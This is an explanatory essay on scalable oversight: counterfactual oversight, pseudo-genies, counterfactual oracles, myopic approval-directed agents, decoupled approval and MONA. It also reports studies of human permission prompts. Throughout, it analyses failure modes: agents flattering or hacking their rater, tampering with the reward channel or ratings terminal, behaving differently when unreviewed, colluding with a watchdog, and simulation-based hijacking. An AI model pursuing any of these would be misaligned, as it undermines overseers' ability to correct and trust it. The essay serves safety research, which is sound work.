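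In his view, the genie asks people for its short-term objectives, while the act-based agent predicts what people would say if asked. The genie therefore makes no errors in predicting its instructions, but it needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. To decide well, people may have to consult other AI systems, which need people in turn. If each decision depends on ten smaller ones, four such steps lead to 10,000 consultations.

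To make the comparison as clean as possible, Christiano described how to convert any genie that behaves safely with human involvement into a "pseudo-genie". When the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the person's response and treats the prediction as the real response.

He then made two claims. The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically. He thought this was obvious. If every prediction is correct, the pseudo-genie receives the same instructions as the genie and does the same things.

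The strong claim is that if the human behaves sensibly, ordinary inaccuracies won't make the pseudo-genie fail catastrophically. That would happen only if it made a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or if the real genie would fail too. This applies the crater argument to a system already assumed to be safe with real people.

Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", and listed some things that could go wrong. A person who answers the genie's hundredth question remembers the previous 99. If the pseudo-genie has only predicted those 99 exchanges, the person it finally telephones has not experienced any of them and may answer differently. Christiano had already acknowledged that users would need to give instructions a little differently. Yudkowsky also wanted assurance that the conversion would not create new ways for the system to optimise its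 human operator.

His other caveat was about "mindcrime", his term for harm to a mind inside a computation. A detailed enough prediction of a person might amount to a simulated person who can suffer. The weak claim holds only if this doesn't count as a catastrophe.

### Ten barrels and a hundred rounds

Yudkowsky's main difficulty with the strong claim was the phrase "obviously and badly wrong". He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red", and the human is astonished that anyone could confuse red with white.

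The AI's prediction was sensible given what it had seen, even though the human finds the error glaring. If it began by treating every possible frequency of red as equally likely, then after nine reds out of nine it should assign a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, to the next barrel being red. More intelligence would not help it see inside. The hidden contents stand for aspects of human values and reasoning that past answers do not fully determine, such as how a person would respond to a new kind of blackmail. Yudkowsky thought this was why people should stay involved.

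Christiano could reply that the remaining 9% is a reason to ask before acting on a guess about a dangerous barrel. This works if the AI realises that it has come to a new barrel and that the answer matters, but in the hard cases it may notice nothing unusual.

Yudkowsky also worried about errors that are each reasonable on their own. Suppose a genie checks a plan with its user from ten different angles, with a 40% chance each time that the user notices a fatal flaw. The most likely response to any single check is "no objection", so a pseudo-genie that always predicts the most likely response will predict ten approvals. If the checks are independent, the chance that a real user would miss the flaw every time is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely, because people tend to miss the same thing each time, and then the real genie would probably fail too.

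He found a slower version more plausible. In this version, a human would make some important remark at least once in 100 rounds of instructions. Silence is the best prediction for any one round, but predicting it for all 100 would be catastrophic. He expected Christiano to answer that a person who had been silent for 99 rounds would almost certainly speak in the last, so predicting silence then would be a large and noticeable error. But a system that only partially understands people might still make that error. There may also be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

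The pseudo-genie could sample responses in proportion to their probability instead of acting on the most likely one, so that the missing remark would reappear at about the right rate. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had suggested the more cautious approach of training a classifier to flag any instruction to which the human would object vigorously with a probability of 1%. In the example of the ten checks, even a rough classifier would probably flag the plan. Christiano added that the classifier might fail if something optimised the plans to get past it, which he thought should never happen. Carey's objection was about this kind of optimisation.

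Neither remedy deals with a slow decline in which each step has less than a 1% chance of drawing an objection. Occasionally consulting the real person would help, provided that the person can still recognise what has gone wrong.

### What they agreed on, and what they didn't

By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky mostly agreed that an AI that works well with human involvement could be converted into one that needs very little, given good enough predictions of people. He thought the conversion would probably take much less effort and insight than building the genie. But he thought the predictions would have to be accurate, not just reasonable given past data. He suspected that full coverage might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level.

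Christiano conceded that even the best predictor will sometimes be wrong, that predictions depend partly on the probabilities the system starts with, and that the strong claim was far from perfectly reassuring. His earlier worry about simulations still applied, since an AI might expect a hostile superintelligence to replace the simulated human and might base its predictions on that expectation. He set this problem aside for the sake of the argument. He described the conversion as about one step in ten of the act-based approach.

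They still disagreed about the consequences of wrong predictions. Christiano expected algorithms to make errors about people, but he did not expect the resulting failures to look malignant. A system that misjudges an instruction does something its user didn't quite want, which is regrettable like any other mistake at work. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that a pseudo-genie would predict its user giving instructions that led to the user's own death. Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" In his view, nobody had yet specified an approval-based design in which every fatal outcome was a prediction error. A perfectly accurate predictor might correctly foresee that Hugh would mistakenly approve an extreme proposal that could kill him. Yudkowsky said that anyone who could specify a useful design that was fatal only when it made a factual error would have solved the problem of friendly AI in principle.

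This objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the weak claim, which assumes a safe genie. If the real Hugh would approve a fatal proposal, the real genie is unsafe too. Somebody still has to build the genie, and the conversion transfers whatever safety it has.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about which parts of human preferences are easy to learn. Yudkowsky used the example of a genie that makes a burrito. It could try to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large ones it expected, without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought this was plausibly much easier than learning everything people care about. Christiano doubted this, because he saw little hope of getting a machine to avoid harm unless it could predict what its user would call harm.

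In another exchange on Arbital, they had the same disagreement about the order "paint all the cars pink". Christiano saw the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user wants the cars painted but also dislikes huge side effects, and the agent can learn about that dislike from the user's reactions. He wanted to turn as many of these problems as possible into learning problems, then find out by experiment which were hard. Researchers could still solve the hardest ones by hand, but he thought it was odd to start there, given the poor record of hand-coded solutions in AI.

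Yudkowsky was willing to see researchers try both approaches in parallel, but he was less confident that experiments would settle the matter in time. He and Christiano disagreed about a system far more capable than any they could test. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix the problem, and if they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were too much like the training problems.

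## Supplying human judgment for every action

An act-based agent needs a substitute for Hugh's opinion each time it acts, and it may act thousands of times an hour. Christiano's solution, which he called counterfactual oversight, was to ask Hugh about a small random share of decisions and predict what he would have said about the rest.

### In the loop, on the loop and in the counterfactual loop

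Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* lists three arrangements that people usually distinguish when they discuss supervising machines. A fully autonomous system runs without supervision. A system with a human in the loop does what a person tells it to do. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. At the water company, an engineer in the loop would approve each valve adjustment, while an engineer on the loop would watch a screen and could press a stop button.

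Christiano added a fourth arrangement, the human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin, which in the post's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. It sends the decision and its context to a person only if the coin comes up heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would eventually say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction. The person's real answer can arrive long after the decision, because its main use is to train the predictor.

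The word "counterfactual" makes this sound more exotic than it is. The system has to estimate

P(feedback | context, heads),

which is an ordinary conditional probability, provided that it cannot tell in advance how the coin will land.

If 0.001% of decisions need review, a system that makes a million decisions a day needs about ten reviews a day. One engineer could spend 48 minutes on each in an eight-hour day. Reviewing all million decisions at two minutes each would take more than 4,000 engineers. Slow answers also do little harm here, so the overseer need not be one person. Christiano mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop" as an extreme case.

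He saw two reasons to keep consulting the human at least occasionally. First, a person who steps in once a century will have forgotten how to do the job, but one who reviews a few decisions a day can stay in practice while overseeing a warehouse full of machines. Second, the predictor needs data. A sophisticated predictor may need very little, since anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can work out that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weak one may need to consult the human often, but many similar machines can share the answers.

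With a strong predictor, any failure is either a wrong prediction or something a human overseer would also have got wrong. This restates the weak claim about the pseudo-genie. Christiano said that even a system with a weak predictor won't fail "by virtue of having different preferences" from its overseer. But the difference between predicting badly and having different preferences is smaller than it sounds, because a predictor that is always wrong about Hugh's attitude to night-time roadworks will behave just like a system that likes them, at least until he corrects it.

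A prediction of human judgment may be better than the judgment of a real person who has to decide in a hurry. Christiano proposed a test: record the context of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and see whether the machine or a person on the spot comes closer to their conclusion. He thought that an autonomous weapon that acted on predictions of what a human would decide, and passed this test, would meet the most common human-rights objections to such weapons, though he worried more that they would make killing cheap.

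In 2015, the Future of Life Institute gave Christiano a grant for this line of work. *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the institute's record of the grant, lists the amount as $50,000 and describes two problems for the project. The system might mispredict the operator and do harm, and the operator might have to judge matters too complex for an unaided person.

### What happens when people approve every action

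Many coding agents now ask developers for permission before running commands on their computers. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests they are willing to say no when they stop to read.

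To measure how well people review the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but that alone would not explain the decline.

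*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer more often can make a system less safe if attention runs down like this. Suppose one guard forwards a handful of commands a day, including one of the day's two dangerous ones, and the fresh reviewer has a 17% chance of catching it. A second guard forwards 500 commands a day, including both dangerous ones, and the tired reviewer has a 5% chance of catching each. On average, the reviewer catches 0.17 dangerous commands a day with the first guard and 0.10 with the second.

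Many users turn approval prompts off. Human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work with people's files. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. Sometimes even the full text of an action isn't enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie in earlier steps.

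Experienced users seem to stop checking each action but interrupt the agent more often when something looks odd, according to an Anthropic study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

Human approval does better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Some reviewed each action, some left the decisions to a model, and some wrote standing rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never". Those who reviewed each action blocked the most overreach, 20.1 percentage points more than those with standing rules and several points more than the model. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions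 themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire people, so the result fits with the decline among Anthropic's testers. It also shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee better judgment.

All these people were answering real requests for approval, whereas counterfactual oversight predicts whether a person would approve. If a company trained a predictor on the clicks of Claude Code's users, the predictor could be right 97% of the time by always answering "approve", but it would never stop an action. Christiano wanted the system to predict what a person would say after careful thought, so the data has to come from people who have thought carefully. The prompts in coding agents provide very little data of that kind, and ten reviews of 48 minutes each might provide much more.

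Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, came closer to this kind of prediction. They asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in imagined situations, then predicted further answers from each person's earlier ones and from the answers of similar people. Their model was right 85.1% of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of cases. Without any of a person's earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%, and having one to four of them improved it by 10.8%. But participants often gave too much or too little permission, and an accurate predictor would copy those mistakes.

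Anthropic's classifier, a different kind of substitute, applies written criteria to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Working out what a particular person would accept was apparently harder than recognising danger.

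### Two learners and an operator

*Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines an action's rating as the one Hugh would give if the system asked him to rate the action instead of taking it. *Concrete approval-directed agents* builds this into a protocol in which one learning algorithm, A, proposes actions and another, B, looks for bad ones.

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system takes it and nobody scores anything.
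2. In the other 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does not, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, the operator examines the proposal. A scores +1 if the action seems good and −1 if it does not. B scores +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 otherwise.
4. The system drops the challenged action and asks A for a new one.

If B assigns probability p to the operator finding a challenge appropriate, its expected score for challenging is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so these scores encourage B to challenge only when p is more than a half. A gets a score only when the operator examines its proposal, so training pushes A to choose every action as if the operator were about to examine it.

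The operator can start as many further approval-directed agents as she needs to find and weigh faults in A's proposal. Christiano considered this help critical. These assistants follow the same protocol, except that all their actions go to B, and a challenge to one of them again requires the operator's judgment.

This could require many reviews. Suppose each review uses 20 assistant actions and B challenges 2% of them. Each review then leads to 0.4 further reviews on average, those lead to 0.16 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 reviews per original challenge. If B challenges 5%, each review leads to one more on average, and the expected total has no limit. The scheme is practical only if few of the assistants' actions need to be challenged.

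### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano set a demanding standard for success. An approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that people can automate, using not many more resources, and in a way its operator is happy with. For example, if an AI system could design a rocket when that was the best way to make paperclips, people should be able to get the same rocket from it without unwanted side effects. He thought meeting this standard depended on three hopes.

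The first, explicability, is that AI systems can explain why they want to do something nearly as well as they can choose what to do. The explanation may take longer than the choice, but it has to be rigorous enough to distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones. Christiano recognized that this is hard to achieve with present methods. A drone can learn to fly from feedback on how well it flies, but it is much harder to build one that can also explain to its operator why a particular motor adjustment was right.

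Efficacy means that the operator, with her assistants' help, can judge proposals as if she were as clever as they are. She can always do this trivially by accepting whatever they tell her, so Christiano wanted all the direction to come from her own choices, with no outside signal of whether the group has judged well.

The procedure is sound only if A cannot learn to produce actions that are useless but immune to criticism, or actions that damage the evaluation itself. The operator can learn about some attacks by running the procedure and seeing what goes wrong. For instance, B or another assistant might rebut a deceptive proposal. But she may have no chance to learn from a threat to her, or from an attack that makes her computer register approval before B has seen anything.

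Explicability and efficacy hardly matter when the operator can observe and score the result after the agent does the task. They matter when the task takes years, when she cannot recognise success, or when a demonstration might interfere with her judgment.

An earlier version of the protocol also protected soundness with a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" algorithm, C, which would filter the output of A or B whenever the operator consulted them. Christiano withdrew the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with C. If they did, nobody could draw safe conclusions from C's limitations, and B might as well do C's job. He added that this failure might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

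### Why the coin has to be unpredictable

Engineers normally train a learning system on labelled examples and then deploy it. The system can fail if the examples differ from the cases it handles after deployment. Suppose the water company trains its agent during a dry summer, when wet ground nearly always means a leak. When it rains in October, the agent mistakes the wet ground for leaks and sends crews to dig across the city.

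The known remedies are to keep collecting examples after deployment and to make them as similar as possible to the real cases. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents random consultation as the extreme form of both. The system makes each decision before a coin flip determines whether that decision becomes a training example. If the learner cannot predict the coin flip, it cannot detect any difference between the reviewed and unreviewed cases. Rainy days are as common among the reviewed cases as among the others, and an agent that errs in 2% of the reviewed cases should err in about 2% of the rest.

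Christiano expected this to be overkill in practice and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator to pick their training data. He was interested in the extreme case because it bears on whether supervised learning can control very powerful systems at all. Before he thought of counterfactual oversight, he had expected that human feedback could help an AI system pursue goals defined in some other way but could not be part of the definition of correct behaviour. The idea largely removed the narrow versions of that worry.

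The guarantee fails if the learner can predict the coin flip that decides whether an action is reviewed. If engineers do reviews only on weekdays, for example, a learner can behave differently on weekends. The guarantee also applies only to average behavior, so it provides little assurance about rare events. If a system makes a million decisions a day and engineers review ten of them, a one-in-a-million mistake will happen about once a day but come up for review about once in 270 years.

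Random selection also doesn't help with the first rainy day. *Handling adversarial errors* points out that any training data, however thorough, will lack some features of the world, so nobody can ever say that training is finished and the system is safe. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) later proved a bound that holds even while the system is learning. Their imitator starts out knowing nothing and asks its human demonstrator for help less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the bound limits how likely the imitator can make it.

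### The oracle whose answers nobody reads

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle uses a similar coin flip, but its purpose is to remove the oracle's incentive to make forecasts that come true because people act on them. For example, if a widely trusted oracle announced that a company's shares would collapse by evening, the announcement would cause the collapse. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), another version of the paper that introduced the design, explains how it removes this incentive.

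With some small probability an "erasure" occurs, and nobody sees the oracle's answer o. An automatic system waits to find out the true value F and scores the answer, for example by −(F − o)². When there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it said. The oracle can thus earn something only when nobody reads its answer, and in those cases its answer cannot affect F. Its best choice is

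o = E[F | erasure],

the expected value of F in a world where the answer stays secret. An answer that talked somebody into releasing the oracle would earn it nothing.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed secret, a company earned its basic profit. If people read the forecast, the company earned 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a basic profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 would earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the secret cases but not in the public ones, because it kept predicting 6 for such a company. A network that learned from the public cases would end up predicting 10.5, which would be accurate only because people believed it (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

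The design limits what people can ask. If they want to know whether a medical treatment will work, they have to be ready to test it whenever an erasure occurs, or the oracle gets no useful feedback. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's reply. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

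Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that Armstrong and Christiano had described the same device. An erasure just means that the current case has become a training example. On this view, counterfactual oversight is a counterfactual oracle that predicts a human, and the system uses the prediction to supervise its own actions. According to Dai, both designs use supervised training, learning that never stops, random selection of cases, and labels the oracle cannot influence.

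The last ingredient fits some of Christiano's designs better than others. In the original counterfactual loop, the system predicts Hugh's advice and Hugh gives it without seeing the prediction, just as the oracle's forecast stays hidden. In the protocol with A and B, however, the operator must read A's proposal to score it. A therefore learns only from proposals that someone has read, unlike Armstrong's oracle, which learns only from unread answers. So Dai's equation holds for imitation but not fully for approval, where a misleading proposal could still earn a good score.

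Dai also thought Armstrong and O'Rourke went too far in calling their designs safe. A system that predicts people only approximately might predict someone who resembles a human but has different values. Dai shared Christiano's worry about intruders taking over the training data, and gave a hostile government or another AI as examples. Training might also produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy on the current case.

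In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, also objected that a clever enough oracle might tamper with the physical machine that produces the score. Dai replied that the danger seemed much smaller when the machine only compares two stored numbers. But he came to think that designers would need a model that tries to be accurate while ignoring any influence it might have over the correct answer, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

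Another commenter pointed out that several groups might run counterfactual oracles at once. If each group flips its own coin, erasing one oracle's forecast leaves the others public. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the others' forecasts have influenced, and self-fulfilling forecasts can return. The groups could prevent this by sharing a coin, but rival investment firms would have little desire to.

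### The simulation worry

Christiano had already examined the strangest item on Dai's list, in *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. In this scenario, an AI system manages a user's computer by doing whatever the user would do, and hands the task to the real user 1% of the time. It receives a message telling it to run a program P. The message says that P will create N exact copies of the system in its present state. Inside P, whenever a copy would consult the user, another program answers in the user's place, and its answer to this message is "run P". The message adds that the system may already be one of the copies.

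The real user would delete the message. But the system is trying to predict what "the user" would say if consulted, and for a copy inside P the answer is different. Let ε be the probability that such an attack is already under way and p the probability that the system runs P. The chance that the copies exist is then

q = ε + p − εp.

If the system weights itself and each expected copy equally, it assigns a probability of qN/(qN + 1) to being a copy, and it runs P with that probability.

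Suppose ε is one in a million, N is ten million, and the system initially has no intention of running P, so p = 0 and q = ε. Then qN = 10, and the chance of being a copy is 10/11, or about 91%. This makes the system 91% likely to run P, which raises q to about 0.91 and qN to about nine million. On the next calculation, the system is almost certain to run P, so the attacker has gained control without interfering with the user or the training data.

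A system could instead respond "Who cares about simulations anyway?", which is also on Christiano's list and is probably what a person who read the message would say. Designers could try to train the system to respond this way. They could run many copies on spare machines during training and delete them later, so that the system learns to expect to be on the "real" computer. But an attacker might simulate the whole training process, including the real computer.

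Christiano was more hopeful that the damage could be limited. If a million similar systems received the message at once, a 1% consultation rate would bring about 10,000 human answers, which the systems could quickly share. Designers could also make potentially catastrophic actions slow enough for corrections to arrive. Alternatively, a system could call the user whenever it estimated even a 0.0001% chance that the user would judge an action a critical failure. This safeguard would work as long as the system assigned at least a one-in-a-million probability to being in the real world, roughly the chance of flipping 20 heads in a row. Christiano preferred a system that can understand that copies of it may exist but does not change its behaviour as a result, although its designers would need to know something about how it reasons.

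He concluded that the problem was probably not a deal-breaker. Even fairly weak reasoners should suffer from it, so researchers would see it long before it became catastrophic. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano (2015) had already distinguished a mild form of the problem, in which the system makes a few errors and people correct them, from a severe one. In the severe form, the system is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. He regarded the severe form as a failure of learning, because a system that has wrongly expected a simulation a hundred times should have noticed the pattern.

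Yudkowsky asked whether an AI's belief that it was a copy would be an error. If a distant superintelligence had to actually run millions of copies of an AI to take it over, it would do so, since running them would take few resources. Most of the systems that believed they were copies would then be right, and a method that removes only false beliefs would not help. Christiano answered that giving every possible copy equal weight was itself a critical failure of learning, and that calling such beliefs true or false presupposed too much philosophy.

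Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, replied to a related argument that Christiano made in 2016. In Christiano's argument, intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast imitations of human data, in case a predictor takes the beings to be the source of what it observes, and then slip in "mistakes" that serve their own ends. The beings would have to pick our world, and the right place in it, out of all the worlds worth exploiting. Cohen and Hutter argued that a predictor will always have a simpler explanation, which is that the data comes directly from one of those worlds. A predictor that favours simple explanations should therefore give very little weight to the explanation involving the beings.

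This is a good reply to the story about distant beings, but a weaker one to the message. The sender of P does not have to guess the right world, because the program starts from the system's exact state. To carry out the threat, however, the sender must obtain that state, and the system's owners can make that difficult with ordinary computer security.

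## Rewarding one action at a time

An oracle scored only on the accuracy of its answer gains nothing from what people do with that answer. Christiano applied the same safeguard to a system that acts. Arthur's choice of a valve setting affects the city's water for months, but Arthur's objective covers only the rating of that one setting. Researchers call this restriction myopia because the agent gives no weight to later ratings.

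Hugh still considers the future when he rates an action, so a myopic agent can act sensibly about it. Myopia only removes the agent's reason to accept a lower rating today in return for higher ones later. An agent that maximised a whole year's ratings might spend the spring making Hugh easier to please, but a myopic agent would get no credit for the higher ratings that followed.

### Arthur and the one-step AIXI

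The idea goes back to Christiano's 2014 design for learning from labelled examples, in which Arthur maximises approval[T](a), the rating it expects Hugh to enter for action a at the current step T. Christiano contrasted this design with AIXI, which plans over many steps. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes another reinforcement learner, based partly on work on oracles. The paper notes that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking", taking control of the source of its own reward.

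In the discussion of the 2014 post, a reader objected that Arthur looked like AIXI with a time horizon of one step, which would still seize the terminal where Hugh types his ratings if it could do so in a single action. Christiano thought that even a one-step AIXI would be much less frightening than the usual kind, since most takeovers need more than one step, but he also argued that Arthur was different from a one-step AIXI.

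An action can affect its own rating by determining which action Hugh rates and by changing Hugh. A one-step AIXI considers both effects, whereas Arthur considers only the first. In Christiano's example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, perhaps because it flatters him, but Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X. Suppose he would give X 0.5 and Y 0.6 without the flattery.

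| | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If Arthur does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A one-step AIXI compares the 0.7 it would get for doing X with the 0.6 it would get for doing Y, so it does X and flatters Hugh. Arthur instead compares the ratings Hugh would give X and Y in the same mood. Y's rating is 0.1 higher in both rows, so Arthur does Y whatever it believes about Hugh's mood. To learn how Hugh would rate each action, Arthur needs him to rate some actions that it did not take.

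The example works because flattery raises all ratings equally. Christiano also considered a less convenient case, in which Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. Say that the normal Hugh would give "do nothing" 0.8 and "hack" 0.1, while a hacked Hugh would give "do nothing" 0.1 and "hack" 1. A one-step AIXI compares 0.8 with 1 and hacks him. Arthur first has to estimate the probability p that the ratings will come from a hacked Hugh. Its expected ratings are

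do nothing: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p

hack: 0.1(1 − p) + p.

Doing nothing is better as long as p is below about 44%. But p depends on what Arthur is going to do, so Arthur will either hack Hugh or leave him alone, whichever it expects to do. Christiano said it was hard to know which would happen, since that would depend on lower-level parts of the agent.

Retroactive ratings make this more worrying, because Hugh, or anyone who takes his place, may enter a rating for step T long after the step is over. The reader imagined a single action in which Arthur cuts the line between itself and the terminal, spends as long as necessary breaking into the terminal, and then enters the maximum rating for that action. This might take months, but Arthur could count it as one step. Christiano agreed that, in the worst case, Arthur might predict that its future self would escape and enter such ratings, and then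 make the prediction come true by acting on them.

He still thought Arthur differed from AIXI, because Arthur has no reason of its own to start this circle, and he thought the main danger came from outsiders who might start it. He also suggested two protections. Designers can make each action too small to contain a whole plan to seize control, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen, so the action cannot change the person who rates it. If people want Hugh to rate whole plans, the problem returns, although they can at least watch a plan unfold and intervene.

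### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this reasoning into a training method for agents that can interfere with any channel people use to instruct them. For example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction might gradually make the user easier to satisfy.

In their model, the user's true approval of action k in state s is δ(s, k), but the agent sees

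δ(s, k) + c.

The offset c depends on the state the agent's behaviour has produced, not on which action the user is rating. A button that adds points to every score would produce such an offset, and so would the flattery in Christiano's example.

A standard reinforcement learner gets feedback on the action it has just taken. Even if it cares only about the current step, it will learn to choose the action with the highest sum of true approval and expected offset. If true approval runs from 0 to 1 and pressing the button adds 10, it will learn to press the button, so myopia alone does not remove the incentive to tamper.

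Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It takes one and asks the user about the other, and the user's answer changes only the probability of the action asked about. Suppose the agent currently chooses X and Y with equal probability. Standard training would give X an average score of 0.7 and Y 0.6, so X would become more common. With decoupling, the flattery is present half the time whichever action the agent asks about, so it adds an average of 0.1 to both scores. X averages 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and Y averages 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so Y becomes more common.

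Uesato and colleagues proved that the expected change to the policy is the same as it would be without tampering. The offset adds the same average amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Since the actions' probabilities must add up to one, a bonus they all share cannot make any of them more likely.

A person could achieve something similar by rating each proposed action before the agent carries it out, because the action cannot distort a rating already given. Decoupling lets the person give feedback after the agent has acted. In REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did their task well. The simulated user did not penalise tampering, so the result did not depend on anyone recognising it. However, one version of the method did learn to tamper when the researchers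 left out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

The guarantee also assumes that tampering affects all ratings equally. The hacked Hugh breaks this assumption because he likes hacking and dislikes inaction. Much ordinary manipulation breaks it too. A persuasive argument for a new reservoir, for example, makes people approve of the reservoir in particular. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that many realistic forms of corruption fall outside their model, but pointed out that some assumption is unavoidable. If tampering replaced every rating with the same number, no method could learn anything from the ratings.

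### From approval to MONA

In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one-step training on language models at Google DeepMind. They cite Christiano's 2014 post as having a similar conceptual aim.

They divide reward hacking into two types. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that reward but insufficient alone. Suppose the water company lets its agent design the form for reporting leaks in January, then rewards it in June for a low number of reports. The agent gets no reward in January for making the form tedious to fill in, and it would get little in June if it only waited. If it does both, it gets a high reward because fewer people report leaks.

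An ordinary reinforcement learner in state s₁ chooses its action to maximise

r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …],

where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below or equal to 1, that determines how much later rewards count. The expectation covers everything that may follow from the action. A purely myopic learner drops it and maximises r(s₁, a₁), which is the same as setting γ to zero. MONA maximises

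r_I(s₁, a₁) + r_A(s₁, a₁).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval term, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as a choice between two sources of foresight. With "foresight-via-optimization", the training algorithm finds which early actions lead to high rewards later, whether or not anybody understands why. With "foresight-via-reward", a person rewards an action immediately because it looks useful for the future. MONA relies entirely on the second, so it reinforces long-term strategies only if they make sense to the overseer. It therefore also misses good strategies whose value people cannot foresee.

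The paper's Theorem 3.1 states the safety argument in terms of "control incentives". An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling that thing could help it do better on its objective. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, each action creates incentives over the current state, every later state and all the rewards along the way. In a MONA agent, each action creates incentives over only the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval. The proof uses a diagram of causes and effects to check which paths from the action end in something the agent is maximising.

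The theorem does not remove an agent's incentive to make its current action look good, if necessary by misleading the person who rates it. But the agent has no reason to prepare a deception that would help it at a later step.

An agent can be competent without being trained to optimize for future outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the approval term equals the future reward an expert would expect to collect after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Unlike an imitator, which can only match the expert, it can improve on the expert's choice at every step. With ideal approval it would be optimal, but nobody has an ideal overseer for the tasks that matter.

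### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where multi-step reward hacking would earn more reward. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave early steps credit for later rewards.

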